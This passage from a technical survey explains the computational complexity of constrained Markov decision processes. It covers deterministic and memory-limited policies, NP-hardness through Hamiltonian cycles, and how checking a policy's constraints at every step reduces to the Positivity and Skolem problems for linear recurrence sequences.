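The effect on everyday work is probably small. The problem was already in P, and practical solvers use floating-point arithmetic and stop at a tolerance, so they were never close to the theoretical worst case. OpenAI's other linear-programming result of the same day disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It shows that on some polytopes the shortest path between two corners along the edges is longer than any polynomial bound. This rules out a polynomial guarantee for the textbook simplex method, which walks along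 such paths. But Huiberts points out that real implementations work differently from the textbook version, and that the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

Without extra limits, the occupancy polytope has no such long paths. Its corners are deterministic policies, and changing the action in one state at a time leads from any corner to any other in at most n steps. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains that policy iteration, a standard MDP algorithm for improving a policy, amounts to a simplex method that takes several of these steps at once. Once H cuts into the polytope, long paths become possible in principle.

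Policy verification gains nothing from the new algorithm when H comes as inequalities, because Gaussian elimination was strongly polynomial already.

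## When limits on the policy make occupancy constraints harder

The linear program for occupancy constraints assumes that the policy may randomize, that the controller sees the current state, and that H is a polytope. For long-run averages, it also assumes that each stationary policy has a single recurrent class. Real problems often violate one of these assumptions. Sometimes a larger linear program can handle the violation, but in one case no algorithm exists.

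### The cost of a deterministic policy

Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, give several reasons to avoid coin flips. Aviation rules may forbid them, random decisions in medicine raise ethical problems, and agents that randomise are hard to coordinate. In their toy example, a traveller has three options:

| Option | Money | Fuel | Time |
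|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

Expected fuel and expected time must each be at most 5. The policy with the lowest expected cost goes slow with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4. Its expected cost is 2.6, and it uses 4.2 units of fuel and 5 of time on average. But every slow trip takes more than 5 units of time, and every fast trip uses more than 5 units of fuel. The only deterministic policy within both limits is to always go medium, which has a cost of 7.

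In the three-state example, the agent starts in A, γ = 0.9 and ρ(B) is capped at 0.15. Requiring a deterministic stationary policy lowers the highest achievable ρ(C) from about 0.245 to 0.

This loss arises when the policy can use neither randomness nor memory. A deterministic policy that counts steps can play a six times and then always play b. The delay multiplies the occupancies of "always b" by 0.9^6 ≈ 0.531, so ρ(B) ≈ 0.142 and ρ(C) ≈ 0.232. Switching between a and b at better-chosen times brings ρ(C) as close to 0.245 as desired, so a designer who rules out randomness but allows memory loses almost nothing here.

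### Why deterministic policies are hard to find

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a directed graph that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete. Eugene Feinberg showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that this question is a special case of finding a deterministic policy under constraints.

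The construction makes each of the n nodes a state and each arc an action that follows the arc with certainty. The run starts in node 1. A deterministic stationary policy picks one outgoing arc per node, so the run follows a fixed route. Either it returns to node 1 after k steps and repeats, or it never returns. If it returns, it is in node 1 at times 0, k, 2k and so on, which gives

ρ(1) = (1 − γ)(1 + γ^k + γ^{2k} + ...) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^k).

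If it never returns, ρ(1) = 1 − γ. For five nodes and γ = 0.9, the possible values are:

| Steps until the return to node 1 | ρ(1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.526 |
| 3 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.244 |
| never | 0.100 |

A route that first returns to its starting node after n steps has visited every node once. So a deterministic stationary policy with ρ(1) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^n) exists exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. The problem is also in NP, because we can check a proposed policy in polynomial time by Gaussian elimination.

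A randomized policy can pass this test without following a Hamiltonian cycle. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) gives a five-node example with γ = 0.9. From node 1, the policy moves to node 2 with probability 0.19 and then alternates between nodes 2 and 3 forever. With probability 0.81, it moves to node 4 and returns to node 1 through node 5, a loop of three steps. Its ρ(1) is 0.1/(1 − 0.81 × 0.729) ≈ 0.244, exactly the value for a Hamiltonian cycle. A linear program may return this policy even if the graph has no such cycle.

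The policy randomises in only one node, consistent with the bound of one extra action per limit. Feinberg and Shwartz extended this bound to countably many states in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996). Removing even a single randomised choice can be NP-hard, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of such choices.

The equation for ρ(1) is equivalent to an upper and a lower limit. With only the upper limit, finding a deterministic policy that satisfies it is easy, because minimising one cost is an ordinary MDP problem, but finding the best such policy is still hard. Suppose the designer maximises ρ(1) subject to ρ(1) ≤ (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^n). The best deterministic stationary policy reaches this limit if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, and otherwise achieves at most 1 − γ. For γ = 1 − 1/n, the two values differ by a factor of about 1.5, so even a polynomial-time method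 that came within 1% of the optimum would decide the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

Similar results hold for other objectives. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) considers the deterministic stationary policies that reach a target with the highest possible probability. Deciding whether one of these policies keeps the discounted cost below a given bound is NP-complete, by reduction from the Hamiltonian path problem.

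### The mixed-integer program

Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, turned the search for a deterministic stationary policy into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It adds a variable Δ(s,a), equal to 0 or 1, for each state-action pair, and two sets of conditions:

Σ_a Δ(s,a) ≤ 1 for each state s, and ρ(s,a) ≤ M Δ(s,a) for each pair.

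The first constraint allows at most one action per state, and the second forces ρ(s,a) to zero for every other action. M is a constant at least as large as any value ρ(s,a) might take, so M = 1 is enough when ρ sums to 1.

Solvers for such programs typically fix the 0–1 variables a few at a time and solve a linear program for each case. In the three-state example, setting Δ(A,b) = 1 forces ρ(A,a) = 0, which makes ρ(B) ≈ 0.267 and violates the cap. Setting Δ(A,b) = 0 leaves only the policy "always a". Before any variable is fixed, the linear program gives an upper bound of 0.245 on the optimal value. Solvers use such bounds to discard cases that cannot beat a solution already found, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of states.

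Without discounting, M is harder to choose. Schmalz and Trevizan study problems in which the agent must reach a goal and occupancies are expected visit counts, which can be very large. If M is too small, the program may exclude the best policy or wrongly appear infeasible. If it is too large, rounding errors can allow a second action in the same state. Schmalz and Trevizan avoid M by using a type of constraint, available in standard solvers, that allows at most one non-zero ρ(s,a) per state.

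### McMahan's approximation scheme

Allowing memory makes a polynomial-time approximation possible. The algorithm in McMahan (2024), *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, takes an MDP with a fixed number of steps, one budget and a reward tolerance ε. It either correctly reports that no deterministic policy stays within the budget or returns one that does, with expected reward at most ε below the best such policy's. All of these policies may depend on the history.

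This guarantee requires the largest reward, r_max, to be at most polynomial in the size of the input. If all rewards are non-negative, another version gets at least 1 − ε times the optimal reward and allows much larger rewards. McMahan notes that some such assumption is unavoidable. Without a bound on rewards, the problem includes a form of the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit) that rules out an additive guarantee.

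The algorithm reverses the problem by minimising cost subject to a reward target, which becomes part of the state. When the policy chooses an action, it also assigns a target to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new targets is at least the current target. Finding the best assignment is itself a knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds the targets down to a grid and handles the next states one at a time. Because it rounds rewards but not costs, all of the error is in the reward.

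The faster version takes time at most proportional to H⁵S⁴A r_max²/ε², where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For 100 steps, three states, two actions, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The actual running time may be lower, but the bound suggests that the mixed-integer program will often be more practical.

For discounted problems, the algorithm cuts the run off once the remaining steps carry negligible weight. This requires every state to have a zero-cost action, so that the policy cannot exceed the budget afterwards. The budget in the three-state example counts time in B, which has only one action, so the example meets this condition only if the cost is moved to action b in A. For a start in A, this move leaves the constraint unchanged, because ρ(B) = 0.9 ρ(A,b) and a cap of 0.15 on ρ(B) is therefore the same as a cap of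 1/6 on ρ(A,b).

Finding any deterministic policy that meets two or more budgets is NP-hard. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets the policy exceed each budget by up to ε. The resulting policy has at least as much reward as the best policy within the budgets. The running time is polynomial for a fixed number of budgets, but the exponent grows with that number.

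Memory can also help when the policy is free to randomise. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected future cost, after every history that can occur, to stay within a bound set by the current state. In its example, the system starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability and moves to s3, where action b has reward 1 and cost 1. The bound is 0 in s1 and 1 in the other two states. A stationary policy can never play b, because it would also play b after s1. A policy with memory plays b only after s2 and earns γ/2. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard under such constraints. For history-dependent policies, they give a polynomial-time algorithm with small errors in reward and cost.

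### Several recurrent classes

Suppose state s has two actions, "stay" and "move", and "move" leads to a state t that the system never leaves. The system starts in s and must spend half its time in each state in the long run. No stationary policy achieves this. If the policy never chooses "move", the system spends all its time in s. If it chooses "move" with any positive probability, the system eventually reaches t and stays there, so its long-run share of time in s is zero.

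A coin flip at the start solves the problem in expectation. On heads the system stays in s forever, and on tails it moves at once. The expected averages are (1/2, 1/2), although each single run has either (1, 0) or (0, 1). This solution works for a population, because half the members are in each state from step 1 on, but it does not work for one machine that has to divide its time between two jobs.

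Discounting hides the difficulty. The stationary policy with p = (1 − γ)/γ has a discounted occupancy of exactly 1/2 in each state. This p is about 0.111 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. But each of these policies has long-run average occupancy (0, 1), so setting γ very close to 1 is not a safe substitute for the long-run average here.

The average flow equations also fail. For state s, the equation is ρ(s,stay) + ρ(s,move) = ρ(s,stay), so ρ(s,move) = 0, and any split between s and t is a solution. Dividing ρ(s,stay) by ρ(s) then gives the policy "always stay", whatever the split. The equations also don't include where the system starts, so a half-and-half split satisfies them even if the system starts in t and can never reach s.

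Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg gave the remedy in *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984). Their linear program has two non-negative unknowns per state-action pair: x(s,a) for the long-run frequencies and y(s,a) for the flow that carries the starting distribution to where it settles. For each state s' it requires

- Σ_a x(s',a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) x(s,a)
- Σ_a x(s',a) + Σ_a y(s',a) = μ_0(s') + Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) y(s,a).

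In the example, the second equation reduces to x(s,stay) + y(s,move) = 1 for s and x(t) = y(s,move) for t. The solution with y(s,move) = 1/2 gives both states a frequency of 1/2. The corresponding policy moves with probability 1/2 at step 0 and never again, so the controller needs a clock but does not have to store the result of a coin flip. In general, every solution x gives the expected averages of some policy, for instance one that picks among deterministic stationary policies at the start. Deciding whether a policy exists therefore stays in P, with twice as many unknowns.

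Requiring the policy to be stationary makes the problem NP-hard. Suppose the starting distribution puts weights w_1, ..., w_n on n copies of s, all leading to the same t. In each copy, a stationary policy either keeps all the weight there or eventually sends all of it to t. The average weight on t over time can therefore be exactly 1/2 only if some of the weights add up to 1/2, and deciding whether they do is the subset sum problem.

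Later methods search for stationary policies that meet extra conditions. Alvaro Velasquez showed in *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control* (2019) that linear programming finds a policy in polynomial time when the policy must make every state reachable from every other. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem NP-hard. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) allows several recurrent classes but requires policies to end up in the MDP's terminal components, which are groups of connected states that no action leaves. In the example the only terminal component is t, so neither method can produce the half-and-half split.

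Jan Křetínský's *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (2021) combines limits on long-run frequencies with rewards and with requirements in linear temporal logic, such as "visit the charger again and again". An automaton tracks progress on the logical requirement, and one linear program covers the MDP and automaton together. The tool *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023) handles the same three kinds of specification. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) points out that adding an automaton can create several recurrent classes even if the policy has only one in the original MDP. A designer who adds a logical requirement should therefore recheck that the policy still has only one recurrent class with the automaton included.

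### Partial observation

If two states look the same to the controller, a memoryless policy must use the same action probabilities in both. In terms of ρ, this means ρ(s,a)/ρ(s) = ρ(s',a)/ρ(s'), which is no longer linear in ρ. Memory helps distinguish the states because past observations carry information about the current state, but there is no general bound on how much memory a policy may need.

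A linear program solves steady-state control for ergodic MDPs with full observation, but the problem is undecidable under partial observation. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999) that, under partial observation, it is also undecidable whether some policy meets a given bound on discounted or average reward. They started from the fact that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic finite automaton accepts some input string with probability above a given threshold. A controller that observes nothing has the same problem, because it can only choose a sequence of actions.

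Discounting makes this less serious in practice. For γ = 0.9, the first 100 steps again determine the occupancies almost exactly, and there are only finitely many deterministic plans of that length, plus mixtures of them. Searching through them is impractically slow, but it settles every case that is not extremely close to the limit. Long-run averages have no such cut-off, and even approximating their best value is undecidable in general.

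Checking a policy stays easy if it has finite memory. The pair of system state and memory state forms an ordinary Markov chain, so linear algebra gives the occupancies.

### Safe sets made of several polytopes

A safe set need not be convex. Suppose a loading bay, state B in the three-state example, must be either nearly idle, with ρ(B) ≤ 0.05, or busy enough to justify staff, with ρ(B) between 0.2 and 0.25. The safe set H is then a union of two polytopes. Since ρ is a single vector, it has to lie in only one of them, so the designer can solve a linear program for each polytope and keep the better answer. Starting from A with γ = 0.9, the largest ρ(C) is 0.082 in the idle case and 0.409 in the busy case, so the busy case gives the optimum, with p ≈ 0.815.

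A mixture of safe policies is no longer guaranteed to be safe. For example, a coin flip between "always a" and the policy with p ≈ 0.815 gives ρ(B) = 0.125, which neither case allows. For the same reason, finding an acceptable policy at each corner of a polytope of starting distributions no longer proves that one exists for the distributions in between.

Solving one program per polytope is fast only if there are few polytopes. If each of 20 rooms must have occupancy either at most 0.01 or at least 0.05, the specification takes 20 lines but describes up to 1,048,576 polytopes. In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) study a similar case, in which several pairs of probabilities must each differ by at least ε. Each pair can do so in two ways, depending on which probability is larger, and the combined problem is NP-complete.

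Requiring a deterministic stationary policy also has this form, because all actions but one must have zero occupancy in each state, which gives one polytope for each way of choosing the actions. Feinberg's proof therefore shows that such combined either-or conditions are NP-hard in general. The 0–1 variables that Dolgov and Durfee use to encode the choice of action can also encode the choice for each room.

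## Why checking a fixed policy at every step is hard

Checking a stationary policy against an occupancy constraint requires solving one system of linear equations. An every-step constraint requires all of the infinitely many distributions μ_0, μ_1, μ_2, ... that the policy produces to lie in H. The initial distribution and the policy's transition matrix M determine the whole sequence, since μ_t = μ_0 M^t, but no known algorithm can always determine whether the sequence stays in H.

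### From an inequality to a recurrence

Take one of the inequalities that define H and move everything to one side, so that the policy satisfies it at time t exactly when some number u_t is at least zero. For the requirement μ(C) ≥ 1/4, this number is u_t = μ_t(C) − 1/4. In general u_t = μ_0 M^t g for some fixed column vector g. (The constant 1/4 fits into g because the entries of μ_t always sum to 1.)

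By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, a basic result of linear algebra, the nth power of an n × n matrix is a weighted sum of its lower powers. Multiplying that equation by μ_0 M^t on the left and by g on the right gives the same relation between the numbers u_t:

u_{t+n} = a_1 u_{t+n−1} + a_2 u_{t+n−2} + ... + a_n u_t.

A linear recurrence sequence is one in which a fixed formula of this kind gives each term from the previous n terms. The smallest such n is the sequence's order. For example, the Fibonacci numbers have order 2.

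Under "always b" in the three-state example, the recurrence is

u_{t+3} = ½ u_{t+2} + ½ u_t.

From the uniform start, the sequence u_t for the constraint μ(C) ≥ 1/4 begins 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 5/24, 11/48. Multiplying u_t by 12 × 2^t preserves every sign and gives the integer sequence 1, 6, 16, 20, 44, ..., which satisfies v_{t+3} = v_{t+2} + 4v_t. The first three terms and both coefficients are positive, so all later terms are positive. This proves that "always b" keeps the share of C above 1/4 forever from this start.

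Policies that mix a and b lose the shortcut. If p is the probability of b in A, the recurrence becomes

u_{t+3} = (3/2 − p) u_{t+2} − ½(1 − p) u_{t+1} + ½p u_t,

which has a minus sign for every p below 1, so positive terms can produce a negative one.

If H has m inequalities, the policy is safe when none of the m corresponding sequences ever goes negative. An algorithm that could decide whether any given linear recurrence sequence ever goes negative could therefore decide whether the policy is safe. This is also true when H is given as a list of corners, because a program can first convert the corners to inequalities, although the conversion may be slow. It is much easier to check that an *equation* holds at every step. A sequence of order n that starts with n zeros stays at zero, so checking the first n steps is enough.

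### Crossing a limit and hitting it

The Positivity Problem asks whether every term of an integer linear recurrence sequence is non-negative. The Skolem Problem asks whether some term is exactly zero. For a Markov chain, these questions become whether a probability ever crosses a threshold and whether it ever equals one. The answers can differ, as the share of C and the threshold 1/4 show:

| Policy | Start (A, B, C) | Share of C over time | Ever exactly 1/4? | Ever below 1/4? |
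|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a | (2/3, 0, 1/3) | 1/3, 1/6, 1/12, ... | no | yes, at t = 1 |
| always a | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | yes, at t = 2 | yes, at t = 3 |
| always b | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 1/4, 3/8, 11/16, ... | yes, at t = 0 | no |
| always b | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3, 1/2, 7/12, ... | no | no |

H includes its boundary, so reaching the boundary is not a violation, and both "always b" rows are safe. The distribution violates an every-step constraint only if it crosses the boundary, so checking the constraint is a Positivity question. Aghamov, Baier and colleagues give an everyday version in *Model Checking Markov Chains as Distribution Transformers* (2024): given today's weather, will there be a day with less than a 50% chance of rain?

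Anyone who could solve the Positivity Problem could also solve the Skolem Problem. If u_n is an integer, then u_n² − 1 is negative when u_n = 0 and non-negative otherwise. So the sequence u_n has a zero exactly when u_n² − 1 has a negative term. We still need to check that u_n² − 1 is also a linear recurrence sequence.

Consider u_{n+2} = u_{n+1} − 2u_n with u_0 = 1 and u_1 = 2:

- u_n: 1, 2, 0, −4, −4, 4, 12, ...
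- u_n²: 1, 4, 0, 16, 16, 16, 144, ...
- u_n² − 1: 0, 3, −1, 15, 15, 15, 143, ...

The squares satisfy w_{n+3} = −w_{n+2} + 2w_{n+1} + 8w_n. In general, squaring a sequence of order k gives a sequence of order at most k(k+1)/2, because the new sequence needs one term for each pair of old ones. Subtracting 1 raises the order by at most one more. The reduction takes polynomial time but raises the order quickly. For example, a Skolem question of order 5 becomes a Positivity question of order up to 16.

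### From a recurrence back to a Markov chain

The sequences that Markov chains produce are not an easy special case of the Positivity Problem, even though the chains' matrices contain only probabilities, because any linear recurrence can be built into a Markov chain. The sequence 1, 2, 0, −4, −4, 4, 12 from above is small enough to illustrate the construction.

We can write the recurrence as a matrix power. Each pair (u_n, u_{n+1}) determines the next by the rule (x, y) → (y, y − 2x), which is multiplication by a 2 × 2 matrix. Applying this rule n times to (1, 2) gives (u_n, u_{n+1}).

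We remove the negative numbers by replacing x with two non-negative amounts, x⁺ and x⁻, such that x = x⁺ − x⁻, and doing the same for y. A positive coefficient sends weight to the copy with the same sign, and a negative coefficient sends it to the copy with the opposite sign. For instance, the −2 in the rule sends twice the weight of x⁺ to y⁻ and twice the weight of x⁻ to y⁺.

**Scale the weights to probabilities.** Here each copy sends out a total weight of 2, so we divide by 2 at every step. The starting weights 1 and 2 add up to 3, so we divide those by 3. (If the totals differ between copies, we divide by the largest and send the remainder to an extra state that the process never leaves.)

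The result is a Markov chain with four states:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| x⁺ | y⁻ with probability 1 |
| x⁻ | y⁺ with probability 1 |
| y⁺ | x⁺ or y⁺ with probability 1/2 each |
| y⁻ | x⁻ or y⁻ with probability 1/2 each |

It starts in x⁺ with probability 1/3 and in y⁺ with probability 2/3. By construction, the share of x⁺ minus the share of x⁻ at time n is u_n/(3 × 2^n). The two shares are 1/3 and 0 at n = 0 and n = 1, 1/6 each at n = 2, and 1/12 and 1/4 at n = 3. So the constraint that the share of x⁺ is at least the share of x⁻ holds through n = 2 and fails at n = 3, when u_n first becomes negative.

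The same steps turn any recurrence of order k into a Markov chain with at most 2k + 1 states and one linear inequality. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action per state, so an algorithm that checks whether a policy satisfies its constraints at every step would also solve the Positivity Problem.

The inequality in this construction compares the probabilities of two states, but a designer often wants only to cap the probability of one. Akshay, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Reachability problems for Markov chains*, showed that the problem is already hard for a single state. Given a source state, a target state and a rational number r, they asked whether the probability of being in the target after n steps equals r for some n, and they reduced the Skolem Problem to this question. According to Vahanwala (2023), in *Skolem and Positivity Completeness of Ergodic Markov Chains*, the techniques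 go back to Turakainen's work on probabilistic automata, and the 2015 construction turns a recurrence of order k into a chain with 4k + 5 states.

For the order-2 example, that would be 13 states. The chains are also unusual because they are reducible, so some states cannot reach others, and periodic, so the process can return to a state only at regular intervals. Most chains people analyse are ergodic, meaning that after some number of steps every state can lead to every other. The 2015 result therefore left open whether ergodic chains are easier to check.

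### A cap on one state of an ergodic chain

Vahanwala closed that gap with a chain of only k + 1 states in which every transition has positive probability. The construction fixes the chain's limiting distribution and uses the recurrence to determine how the chain approaches it.

For the same order-2 sequence, the chain has three states. Suppose it converges to the uniform distribution. We can then describe any distribution by its deviations from uniform, meaning each state's probability minus 1/3. The three deviations sum to zero, so the first two, d_1 and d_2, determine the third. For example, if the process is certain to be in state 1, then d_1 = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and d_2 = −1/3.

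Now we let the deviations carry the recurrence. Setting d_1 = (2/3)x and d_2 = −y/6 makes the start in state 1 correspond to the pair (1, 2), as it should, and turns the rule (x, y) → (y, y − 2x) into

(d_1, d_2) → (−4d_2, ½d_1 + d_2).

Without scaling, this rule would produce negative probabilities, because −4d_2 can be much larger than the 1/3 available. Dividing the result by 16 at each step keeps the deviations small enough, and it changes the size of u_n but not its sign.

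Applying the rule to the deviation of each state in turn, and adding the uniform distribution back, gives the transition probabilities:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40/96 | 32/96 | 24/96 |
| 2 | 16/96 | 35/96 | 45/96 |
| 3 | 40/96 | 29/96 | 27/96 |

If the process starts in state 1, the probability of being there after n steps is exactly 1/3 + (2/3)u_n/16^n:

| n | u_n | Probability of state 1 |
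|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.416667 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.333333 (exactly 1/3) |
| 3 | −4 | 0.332682 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.333293 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.333336 |

So the probability equals 1/3 when a term of the sequence is zero and falls below 1/3 when a term is negative. These transition probabilities could easily come from an ordinary policy in an ordinary three-state MDP.

For longer recurrences, Vahanwala's method must start from k consecutive non-zero terms, which is easy to arrange. If a term is negative, the Positivity Problem is answered. Zeros at the beginning can be skipped once the sequence is split into parts that are either zero throughout or have finitely many zeros.

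Aghamov and colleagues extended the construction to other kinds of target set and showed that the designer can prescribe any stationary distribution with positive entries. Fixing a particular long-run distribution therefore does not make the problem easier. Because M is a matrix of probabilities, one of its eigenvalues is always 1 and only the others can encode a recurrence, which reduces the problem by about one dimension.

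Checking is difficult because the construction sets the floor on the probability of state 1 exactly at the value where the distribution settles. If the floor were 0.33, the distribution would clearly be safe once it was close to its limit, and a finite check would prove it, as the next section explains. With the floor at 1/3, the distribution keeps approaching the edge of H, and a check has to establish that it never crosses that edge.

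Simulation can't settle such a case. In this chain the deviation shrinks by a factor of about 11 per step, and from step 16 onwards standard double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish the probability from 1/3. Computing with exact fractions avoids the rounding error but can still check only finitely many steps. For most purposes a violation in the seventeenth decimal place does no harm, and a designer who can accept a small margin should use one.

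### What "Positivity-hard" means

Piribauer and Baier (2024), in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, call a problem Positivity-hard if the Positivity Problem reduces to it. Nobody knows an algorithm, even a slow one, for a Positivity-hard problem, whereas an NP-complete problem, such as finding a deterministic policy under occupancy constraints, can always be solved by trying all the candidates. Nobody has proved that an algorithm for the Positivity Problem is impossible, although such a proof exists for steady-state control under partial observation.

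If the Positivity Problem is undecidable, so is every Positivity-hard problem. Some Positivity-hard problems could be undecidable even if the Positivity Problem is decidable, because they can be harder than the Positivity Problem itself. Policy verification is Positivity-hard, but it also reduces to the Positivity Problem, so an algorithm for either problem would give an algorithm for the other.

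Any algorithm that checks a fixed policy at every step would probably be slow in the worst case. Piribauer and Baier note that the Positivity Problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement of the form "for all real numbers..." is true, and that problem is coNP-hard. The reduction from Positivity to Markov chains takes polynomial time, so verifying a policy at every step is also coNP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method works for all chains.

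Piribauer and Baier prove the same kind of hardness for several other questions about MDPs, including the best achievable probability that a battery never runs out and the conditional value-at-risk, a measure of average loss in the worst cases. In these problems the hardness can come from the choice of actions. Some of the quantities, such as conditional expectations, take only polynomial time to compute in a Markov chain, which has no actions to choose. Every-step constraints are hard to check even when the policy is fixed, so simplifying the policy does not remove the hardness.

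### Why the sequences are hard to predict

The behaviour of a linear recurrence sequence depends on its characteristic roots, the solutions λ of

λ^k = a_1 λ^{k−1} + ... + a_k.

For a sequence that comes from a Markov chain, the characteristic roots are eigenvalues of M. If no root is repeated, the sequence is called simple, and u_n is a sum of terms c λ^n, where each λ is a root and each c is a constant. A repeated root adds terms such as n λ^n.

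The terms from the roots with the largest absolute value, called the dominant roots, eventually outweigh the rest. If there is a single dominant root and it is positive, the sign of its coefficient determines the sign of u_n from some point on. But several complex roots can share the largest absolute value. Their terms then oscillate at different frequencies and occasionally almost cancel. When they do, smaller terms determine the sign of u_n, so an algorithm would have to determine how nearly and how often the dominant terms can cancel.

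Known methods stop at a question about how closely fractions can approximate certain irrational numbers. Ouaknine and Worrell showed in 2014 that an algorithm for the Positivity Problem at order 6 would make it possible to compute how closely some of these numbers can be approximated, which is beyond current number theory. Vahanwala's reduction encodes an order-6 recurrence in an ergodic chain with seven states, so the obstacle arises even when the state space is small.

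The Skolem Problem is hard because we don't know when we can stop looking for a zero. We can split a sequence into finitely many parts and assume that each is non-degenerate, meaning that no ratio of two different roots is a root of unity (a number with some power equal to 1). By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, a non-degenerate sequence that is not zero throughout has only finitely many zeros. But Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026) note in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* that no known proof of the theorem provides a way to find them, so even if the first billion terms contain no zero, a later term might be zero.

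### The cases that mathematicians have settled

| | Skolem Problem | Positivity Problem |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences | algorithm up to order 4 | algorithm up to order 5 |
| Simple sequences | algorithm for every order, if two conjectures hold | algorithm up to order 9 |

The order-4 result for the Skolem Problem dates from the 1980s and originally covered real numbers. Bacik (2025) extended it to complex algebraic numbers in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) notes that there is also an algorithm for non-degenerate sequences of any order with at most three dominant roots, but the problem is open for order 5 in general.

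Vahanwala reports neither an algorithm nor a hardness result for the Positivity Problem for simple sequences of order 10 and above. An algorithm does exist for a weaker question, whether all but finitely many terms of a simple sequence of any order are non-negative. A designer can use it to decide whether a policy with a diagonalisable transition matrix meets a constraint at every step from some point on. The algorithm does not give a time by which the violations end, so it cannot show that there are none.

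The conditional method for simple sequences in the table, due to Bilu and colleagues, runs two searches side by side. One looks for a zero, and the other looks for a whole number m that divides no term, which would prove that there is no zero. For example, dividing 1 + 2^n by 7 leaves remainders 2, 3, 5, repeating in that order forever, so 1 + 2^n is never zero. If the Skolem Conjecture is true, one of the two searches always succeeds, provided the sequence is also continued backwards to negative n. The method needs a second conjecture, the p-adic Schanuel Conjecture, to deal with zeros at negative n.

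Bacik (2026), in *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, stresses that this method needs the conjectures only to guarantee that it finishes, and that any answer it gives is correct whether or not they hold. Bacik also shows that the second search cannot be limited to powers of primes. The sequence (1 + 2^n)(1 + (−4)^n) is never zero, yet every power of every odd prime divides one of its terms.

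Aghamov and colleagues mention a tool that implements the method of Bilu and colleagues. The tool checks whether a probability ever exactly equals a threshold, but a probability can jump from one side of the threshold to the other without equaling it, as in the first row of the table for μ(C) above. A proof that the sequence has no zero therefore doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

### A conditional algorithm for the whole Skolem Problem

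Luca and colleagues proposed the first algorithm that would solve the Skolem Problem for all sequences, including those with repeated roots. They define the height H of a sequence as the largest of its order and the absolute values of its coefficients and initial terms. (This H is a number, not the safe set.) If a certain conjecture about prime numbers is true, then a non-degenerate sequence of sufficiently large height has no zeros beyond

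n = exp(exp(10 H log H)).

The algorithm would compute every term up to this bound and look for a zero.

Luca and colleagues suppose that u_n = 0 for some larger n and write n as P + m, where P is a prime slightly below n and m is much smaller. Modulo P, raising the characteristic roots to the power P only rearranges them, so u_n = 0 implies that P divides a number calculated from m alone. They call a prime P "good" if P can divide this number only when the number is zero, and they prove that almost all primes are good.

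Each good prime shortly before n thus gives a different zero of one of a limited collection of sequences. A theorem of Amoroso and Viada bounds the number of these zeros, so a zero at a very large n can occur only if there are unusually few good primes just before n.

The Cramér–Granville conjecture predicts that the gap after a prime p is never much more than a constant times (log p)². To rule out such a shortage, Luca and colleagues need the same to be true of gaps between good primes. The evidence for ordinary primes is encouraging. Among primes up to 4 × 10^18, the largest ratio of a gap to (log p)² is about 0.92. But Cramér proved only a much weaker limit of roughly √p log p, and his proof assumes the Riemann hypothesis. For p near 10^18, that limit is about 40 billion, while (log p)² is about 1,700.

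The algorithm would be useless in practice even if the conjecture were proved. For a height of 12, the bound on n has more than 10^129 digits. The bound may not apply below some unknown height, and someone would have to settle the finitely many sequences that small separately. Unlike the method for simple sequences, this algorithm also depends on its conjecture for correctness. If the conjecture is false, the algorithm may report that there is no zero when there is one.

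In the unconditional part of the work, Luca and colleagues prove that the values of n at which at least one non-degenerate sequence has a zero beyond that sequence's bound make up a vanishing share of the integers. An algorithm can therefore always decide whether a given sequence has a zero within a fixed set that contains almost all integers.

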